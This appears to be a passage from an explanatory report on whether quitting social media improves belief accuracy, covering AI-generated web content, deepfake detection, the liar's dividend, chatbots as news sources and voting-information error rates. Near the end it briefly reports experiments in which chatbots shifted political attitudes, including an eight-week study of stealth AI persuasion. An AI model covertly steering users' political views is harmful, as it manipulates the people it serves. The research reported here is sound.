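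The trials also don't measure everything people lose. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* points out that people who leave social media may stop hearing about their own friends, workplaces and clubs. News quizzes don't cover this kind of information, such as a cousin's new baby or a change to football practice. One participant in the 2018 study, who described themselves as a bit of an introvert, said they felt very cut off from people they liked. The typical user in that study wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. After a month off, the amount people wanted for another four weeks fell by at most 14 percent, so most of them still valued something about Facebook even though they said the break had been good for them.

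People may be able to keep the better mood without giving up the news. Altay and colleagues found that people who followed two news accounts for two weeks came to know more about current affairs. But replacing one source of news with another only helps if people keep reading the new one. In the 2024 American trial, the researchers also encouraged half of the participants to install an app with daily reminders to read politically balanced news, and Zengin reports that this had mostly null effects.

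The trade-off looks best for young women who quit Instagram. They had the largest gain in mood of any group in the 2020 study, and people who left Instagram did not become detectably less informed. The choice is harder for older Facebook users. Their mood improved more than that of younger users, but quitting Facebook reduced people's knowledge of the news.

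## What AI-generated content changes

Most of the trials described so far used data from 2018 to 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI-generated text, pictures and video have since become common online. The best figures from 2026 do not suggest that most people now see enough falsehoods for giving up news or social media to make their beliefs more accurate. But people can no longer tell whether a picture is real just by looking closely, so the accuracy of their beliefs depends more on which sources they use.

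### Which conditions of the trials still hold

Quitting probably had so little effect on false beliefs partly because people who left Facebook for a few weeks still supported the same party, talked to the same friends and kept beliefs they had held for years. Those reasons would still apply today, whether people or AI produced the posts.

The 2020 studies relied on the verdicts of Meta's outside fact-checkers. Meta stopped using them in the United States in 2025, so researchers can't repeat those measurements there in the same way. Language models have taken over some of this work. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) calls them a primary tool for fact-checking and moderation on social media.

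People who leave a platform now can also ask a chatbot about the news, which people who quit in 2020 could not do. The 23-country trial, which was due to collect data during 2026, should show how cutting back affects news knowledge under these conditions.

### How much AI-generated text websites publish

Even if AI-generated content is common on the web, people may not read much of it, and what they do read may be accurate. The best figures are on how much of it websites publish. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive. All three studies ran the text through programs that look for patterns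 typical of AI writing.

| Study | Pages counted | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Only the most linked-to sites | 11.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Only the least linked-to sites | 27.5% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
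| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published, by mid-2025 | 35% |

The estimates of 24 and 10 percent probably differ mainly because the researchers handled detection errors differently. Bestvater's team reported the share of pages that one program flagged, while Visokay's team combined two programs and corrected for the AI text the programs miss and the human text they wrongly flag. The estimate of over a third is uncertain because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center notes that those pages are not a random sample.

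The share of all web pages with AI text has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. Most of that growth has come from sites that few others link to, such as those of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Such pages are unlikely to mislead anyone about an election. Only about 1 percent of pages on American government and university domains showed signs of AI writing. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, in which about 9 percent showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local outlets.

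### How much people see, and how much is false

Those page counts probably overstate how much AI-generated text people see on the web, since they give unvisited pages the same weight as popular ones. But they leave out pictures and video, which fill much of a feed on Instagram or TikTok.

In February 2026, 60 percent of American adults said they had read the AI summaries that appear above search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 10 percent of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent, and that 1 percent called them their main source of news. These figures show how many people see some AI-generated text, but not what share of their reading it makes up. The 2020 figures on untrustworthy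 sources came from Meta's own records, and an equally complete count of AI-generated posts would need similar access to platform records.

It is also hard to say how much AI-generated content is false. Dolezal and colleagues checked whether factual errors became more common on new websites as the share of AI text rose between 2022 and 2025. They found no significant relationship, though errors were slightly less common when the AI share was higher (a correlation of −0.19). However, they compared only 33 monthly samples, and the AI share rose for most of that time, so other changes over the same years could have hidden a small increase in errors. They did not study pictures or video.

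Fact-checkers instead measure what share of the falsehoods they examine involve AI. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a report from a European network of fact-checkers, counted 210 such cases among 1,361 fact-checks in June 2026, or 15 percent. The share was slightly higher in December 2025, at 252 of 1,605 (EDMO, 2026). Agência Brasil (2026) reports that a study of fact-checks in several languages found 160 cases of AI-generated falsehoods in 2023 and 578 in 2025.

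These counts show that AI-generated falsehoods have become more common among the stories fact-checkers choose to examine. They don't show what share of AI-generated content is false, because fact-checkers have no reason to investigate harmless images. None of these sources gives the false share of everything a person sees, which is the number that matters most for belief accuracy.

### How far the false share would have to rise

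The break-even formula is useful even without a 2026 value for m, the false share of what a person sees. The table below uses it to show the factor by which false posts would have to increase, with true posts unchanged, before reading did more harm than good. It assumes that people believe false posts as readily as true ones, as they might if fakes became perfectly convincing.

| False share at the start | Equal weights | False belief counts five times as much | False belief counts ten times as much |
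|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 90 times | 18 times | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 times | 3.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 14% | 6.1 times | 1.2 times | Already past break-even |

In 2020, untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median American Facebook user saw and at least 14 percent of what the most exposed 2.5 percent of users saw. The table treats everything from those sources as false, so its figures are too pessimistic.

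If Europe's fact-checks are typical of all falsehoods, and nobody would have made the AI-generated ones without AI, then AI has increased the number of falsehoods by about 18 percent (210 ÷ 1,151). That increase is far too small to make quitting worthwhile for the median user. For the most exposed users, it is almost enough if a false belief counts five times as much as a true one. AI therefore strengthens the case for cutting back mainly for people who already had the most reason to.

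These calculations are rough. Fact-checkers can examine only a limited number of stories a month, so their counts could stay steady even if the number of falsehoods doubled. The true number may have grown much more than 18 percent, but it would have to grow enormously to change the answer for a typical user.

### Whether people can tell what AI made

People are poor at recognising AI-generated content. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers and found that people were right about 52 percent of the time for text, 53 percent for images and 57 percent for video. None of these results was reliably better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and image and video generators have improved since then.

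Campante, Durante and colleagues ran a larger and more recent test of images in Germany in early 2025, reported in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026). They showed thousands of readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected national newspaper, three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated one. Readers could answer that the left picture, the right picture, both or neither came from AI, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The readers were right 28 percent of the time, and only 207 out of about 8,470 got all three pairs right.

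The test was harder than an ordinary feed in some ways, because the researchers had based the fakes on real news photographs, and readers could not see who had posted a picture or look for it elsewhere. But most people who did badly knew that they were struggling, which makes them less likely to trust a picture too much. Of the readers who got every pair wrong, about 85 percent rated the quiz's difficulty at 5 or 6 on a scale from 0 to 6.

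Software can detect some AI text that people miss, but not all of it. One program that Visokay's team tested caught only about 15 percent of the AI-generated text in a multilingual set of samples.

Recognising AI content is a different skill from recognising falsehoods. An AI-written page about council tax may be accurate, and a real photograph with the wrong caption can mislead people. EDMO's list of the most widespread false stories in Europe in June 2026 included both AI-generated videos of football fans and real pictures from other events that people passed off as protests in Albania. Someone who avoided everything made with AI could still have seen the real pictures.

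### Accepting fakes

AI-generated content could make people believe fakes or doubt what is real. Most warnings have been about fakes, and there are good reasons to think this danger is exaggerated. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that a shortage of false content had never limited its influence. Anyone who wanted rumours about vaccines could already find more than they had time to read, so new fakes will mostly compete with old ones for the same small audience.

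Higher-quality fakes may not matter much either. The Meta trial suggested that people who see the most untrustworthy content have chosen to follow its sources, and a crude fake may be enough for someone who already agrees with it. EDMO's examples from June, such as a fan dressed as Adolf Hitler at a Germany match, seem designed more to amuse or outrage people than to change their minds.

The argument is weaker where fakes used to cost too much to be worth making. Few people would have paid an actor and a film crew to discredit a town council candidate, but anyone can now make a similar video at home. Local papers have also closed in many places, so there may be no report to contradict the video. Even there, leaving social media would protect people only if their neighbours didn't tell them what the video showed.

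### Doubting what is real

Doubt could do more damage than fakes because true claims are far more common. The reader in the earlier example sees 950 true claims and 50 false ones, and accepts 60 percent of the true ones. If AI added 50 false claims that were as believable as the true ones, the reader would form 30 more false beliefs. If missing a true claim counts as much as believing a false one, suspicion would do the same damage by lowering the reader's acceptance of true claims from 60 percent to about 57.

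People seem ready to be suspicious. Most American adults surveyed by Dolezal and colleagues thought they were seeing incorrect information more often as AI content spread, but the team's data showed no such increase. Adults who rarely used AI were more likely to think it was harming the internet in ways like this.

Politicians can exploit this suspicion. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gets by dismissing true evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether this benefit exists. The researchers told participants about political scandals and varied how the politician responded. They expected false denials to work both by making people unsure what was true and by rallying supporters against the politician's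 opponents.

A politician who called a true story fake kept more support than one who apologised or said nothing, and this held among voters of different parties. The tactic worked less well when there was video of the wrongdoing, according to Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. That exception may not last, because AI video has become cheaper and more convincing since the researchers published these results. A viewer who knows that anyone can fake a video has less reason to think a denial is absurd.

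The experiments are better evidence about support for politicians than about belief, since someone can believe that a senator took a bribe and still vote for them out of loyalty. But a guilty politician and an innocent one would both say that the recording was fake, so a voter learns almost nothing from the denial and should not be persuaded by it.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that doubt about recordings would also weaken people's trust in each other. People learn most of what they know from what others tell them, and recordings make this testimony more reliable. A recording can settle a particular dispute, such as one over what a president said in a meeting. People are also more careful to tell the truth because they know that somebody may be recording. If anyone can fake a recording, recordings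 can no longer settle disputes, and liars have less reason to worry about being caught.

A numerical example shows how much evidence could be lost. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a senator took a bribe, and then sees a video of it. If the senator were guilty, there would be a 20 percent chance of such a video appearing. If the senator were innocent, the chance of seeing one depends on how easy it is to make a fake:

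| Chance of such a video if the senator is innocent | Chance of guilt after seeing the video |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% |
| 5% | 63% |
| 20% | 30% |

In the last row, the video is worthless as evidence, so Ruth should ignore it. But she would still know less than she did when recordings were hard to fake.

Joshua Habgood-Coote, another philosopher, thinks such fears are exaggerated. People have faked photographs since the nineteenth century, and photographs were trustworthy only when they came from people and institutions with good habits, such as keeping negatives and sacking photographers who cheated. If this is right, societies can adapt to AI video by strengthening those habits.

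The example supports Habgood-Coote's point. Suppose fakes are common enough to give the 5 percent in the middle row, but a newspaper checks videos before publishing them, catching 24 of every 25 fakes and passing every real one. The chance that it publishes a false video of an innocent senator is then 0.2 percent, and Ruth can again be 98 percent sure. But she can no longer learn much from a video posted by a stranger.

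Quitting social media would not restore that ability. Someone who has left Facebook still has to decide whether to believe a friend who describes a video, and the friend may know no more about where it came from.

### What the newspaper's readers did next

The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* quiz was part of a field experiment on how readers respond when they discover they can't recognise fakes. Campante and colleagues had 17,199 people, about 94 percent of them subscribers, take one of two quizzes between 25 February and 9 March 2025. The treatment group tried to spot the AI-generated pictures. The control group said which countries real pictures came from, and got 88 percent right.

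People who had taken the AI quiz were 0.31 SD more concerned about misinformation and trusted the media slightly less. Trust fell by 0.05 SD in the July 2026 version of the results and by 0.1 SD in the summary by Campante and colleagues. It fell for every source the researchers asked about, from public broadcasters to TikTok. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by only 0.02 points from about 2.9, and trust in Instagram by 0.05 from about 0.76.

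But these readers then used the newspaper more. Among the roughly 6,000 people whose visits the researchers could track, the treatment group visited its pages 2.5 percent more often than the control group over the next three days. Over two weeks, the difference was about 1.5 percent and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. After five months, roughly 3 percent of the treatment group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with 4 percent of the control group.

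The researchers' explanation is that readers compare sources. Suppose a newspaper is right 95 percent of the time and a social media feed is right 80 percent of the time. If AI lowers these figures to 93 and 70 percent, a reader should trust both less, but the newspaper's advantage grows from 15 points to 23. The newspaper's accuracy falls less because its journalists can check pictures before printing them.

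The details mostly fit this explanation. The extra visits were to stories about politics and the economy, where misinformation matters most, and not to sport. Readers went to the newspaper directly rather than through links on social media. However, only people who had read the newspaper heavily before the quiz visited more, although those who had rarely read it arguably had the most to gain.

### Filtering or quitting

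The experiment gives some support to filtering news rather than quitting it. Readers who learned that they could not reliably tell by sight what was real went back to a source with a good record, which is consistent with critical ignoring. If they had concluded that all sources were equally unreliable, visits should have fallen and cancellations should have risen.

But the researchers did not measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate, or whether readers spent less time on the feeds they now trusted less. Nearly all of the participants already paid for a good newspaper, and someone whose favourite source is a forum about miracle cures might rely on the forum more after taking the same quiz. The study is also worth repeating because the effects were small and a survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no lasting effect on concern about misinformation. The team ran another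 trial with the newspaper in September 2025, according to the trial's registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025).

The stronger argument for filtering is that fakes are hard to recognise. A careful person could once hope to judge each post on its merits. If people do little better than chance at spotting fake pictures, judging posts one by one is mostly wasted effort, but they can still judge who published them. Lateral reading, which means checking what other sources say about a publisher, works just as well when AI wrote the page. Quitting also avoids the fakes, but it means missing verified reports, which have become more valuable.

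### Asking a chatbot instead of scrolling

Someone who leaves social media might replace it with a chatbot. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a series of randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants who asked a chatbot about politics gained about as much knowledge as those who searched the internet themselves. The study concludes that the shift to chatbots may not increase belief in political misinformation.

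*The News with ChatGPT* reports a less encouraging result from an experiment with 921 people in the United States and India. People who got news through GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, said they had learned more than people who used Google News did, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones. The effect was strongest for those who had a conversation with the chatbot. This resembles the Korean finding that people who come across news by chance on social media feel better informed than they are. The British trials deserve more weight because they had three times as many participants. The studies also tested different things, and a chatbot can answer a specific question well but still be bad at choosing the day's news.

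People can also use a chatbot to check a rumour. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested this with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, using real pictures with false captions, such as a claim that more than 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania. A chatbot that questioned people about the picture immediately improved their discernment by about 0.1 standard deviations. A week later, when they judged without help, the advantage had gone, and in India and Singapore they did worse than the control group.

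An MIT study found a similar pattern. In *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Conner-Simons reports that 67 people judged headlines with pictures over four weeks and were 21 percent more accurate when a chatbot helped them. But MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that their ability to detect fake news on their own fell 15 percent. With so few participants, the size of that fall is uncertain. The study's paper, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), includes a conversation in which a participant thought a true story about elections in Kyrgyzstan was probably fake, then became 100 percent certain it was real after talking to the chatbot. The participant would presumably have been just as certain if the chatbot had been wrong.

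Chatbots could also push people towards particular opinions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) cites experiments in which conversations with AI shifted political attitudes and the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. This may be hard to do unnoticed outside a short experiment, though. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave people a chatbot that tried to work arguments about universal basic income into ordinary conversations. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give it more openings, but 40 percent of participants still never encountered the arguments.

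A chatbot's main weakness as a replacement for a feed is that people usually have to ask it something, whereas Facebook also showed news to people who weren't looking for it. If Ruth wonders whether a manufacturer has recalled her blood pressure medicine, a chatbot that searches the web can probably tell her, but it won't help if she never thinks to ask. A chatbot is therefore better at correcting a rumour somebody has already heard than at telling them about events they haven't heard of. So far people seem to use chatbots alongside the news rather than instead of it, since *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* found more chatbot use among people who already followed a variety of news and were interested in politics.

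### How often chatbots get voting questions wrong

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. McQue (2026) reported the results for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The researchers took their questions from Google's most common search suggestions, so the questions resembled what voters ask.

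Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, gives the figures for October:

| Answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Voting rules: outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Voting rules: could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline | 5.9% |
| All questions: at least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| All questions: a clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |

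Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. One in three of Claude's answers about voting rules was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may not have been active because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had also checked the ordinary website and got similar results. The chatbots refused, failed or gave an error on 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

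Chatbots have probably become more accurate. In an early 2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert raters judged about half of 130 answers inaccurate. States United's *AI and Elections*, which tested ChatGPT and Google's AI before the 2026 midterms, found that accuracy was improving but answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. The two tests used different questions and scoring.

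A reader who believes every answer, and counts a false belief as much as a true one, is better off asking as long as fewer than 50 percent of the answers are false. Error rates of 5 or 14 percent are far below that. But a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting. If a false belief counts ten times as much as a true one, the same reader is better off not asking once more than 9 percent of the answers are false, and the error rate for voting rules is higher than that.

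Overconfidence makes this worse. As shown earlier, someone who starts with no view and treats a source as 95 percent reliable gains accuracy only if the source is right more than 72.5 percent of the time. On voting rules, ChatGPT was well above that level, Copilot just above it and Claude below it. The comparison is rough because an answer with one outdated fact may also contain several correct ones. For a registration deadline, it is safer to use the chatbot to find the election office's website and read the date there.
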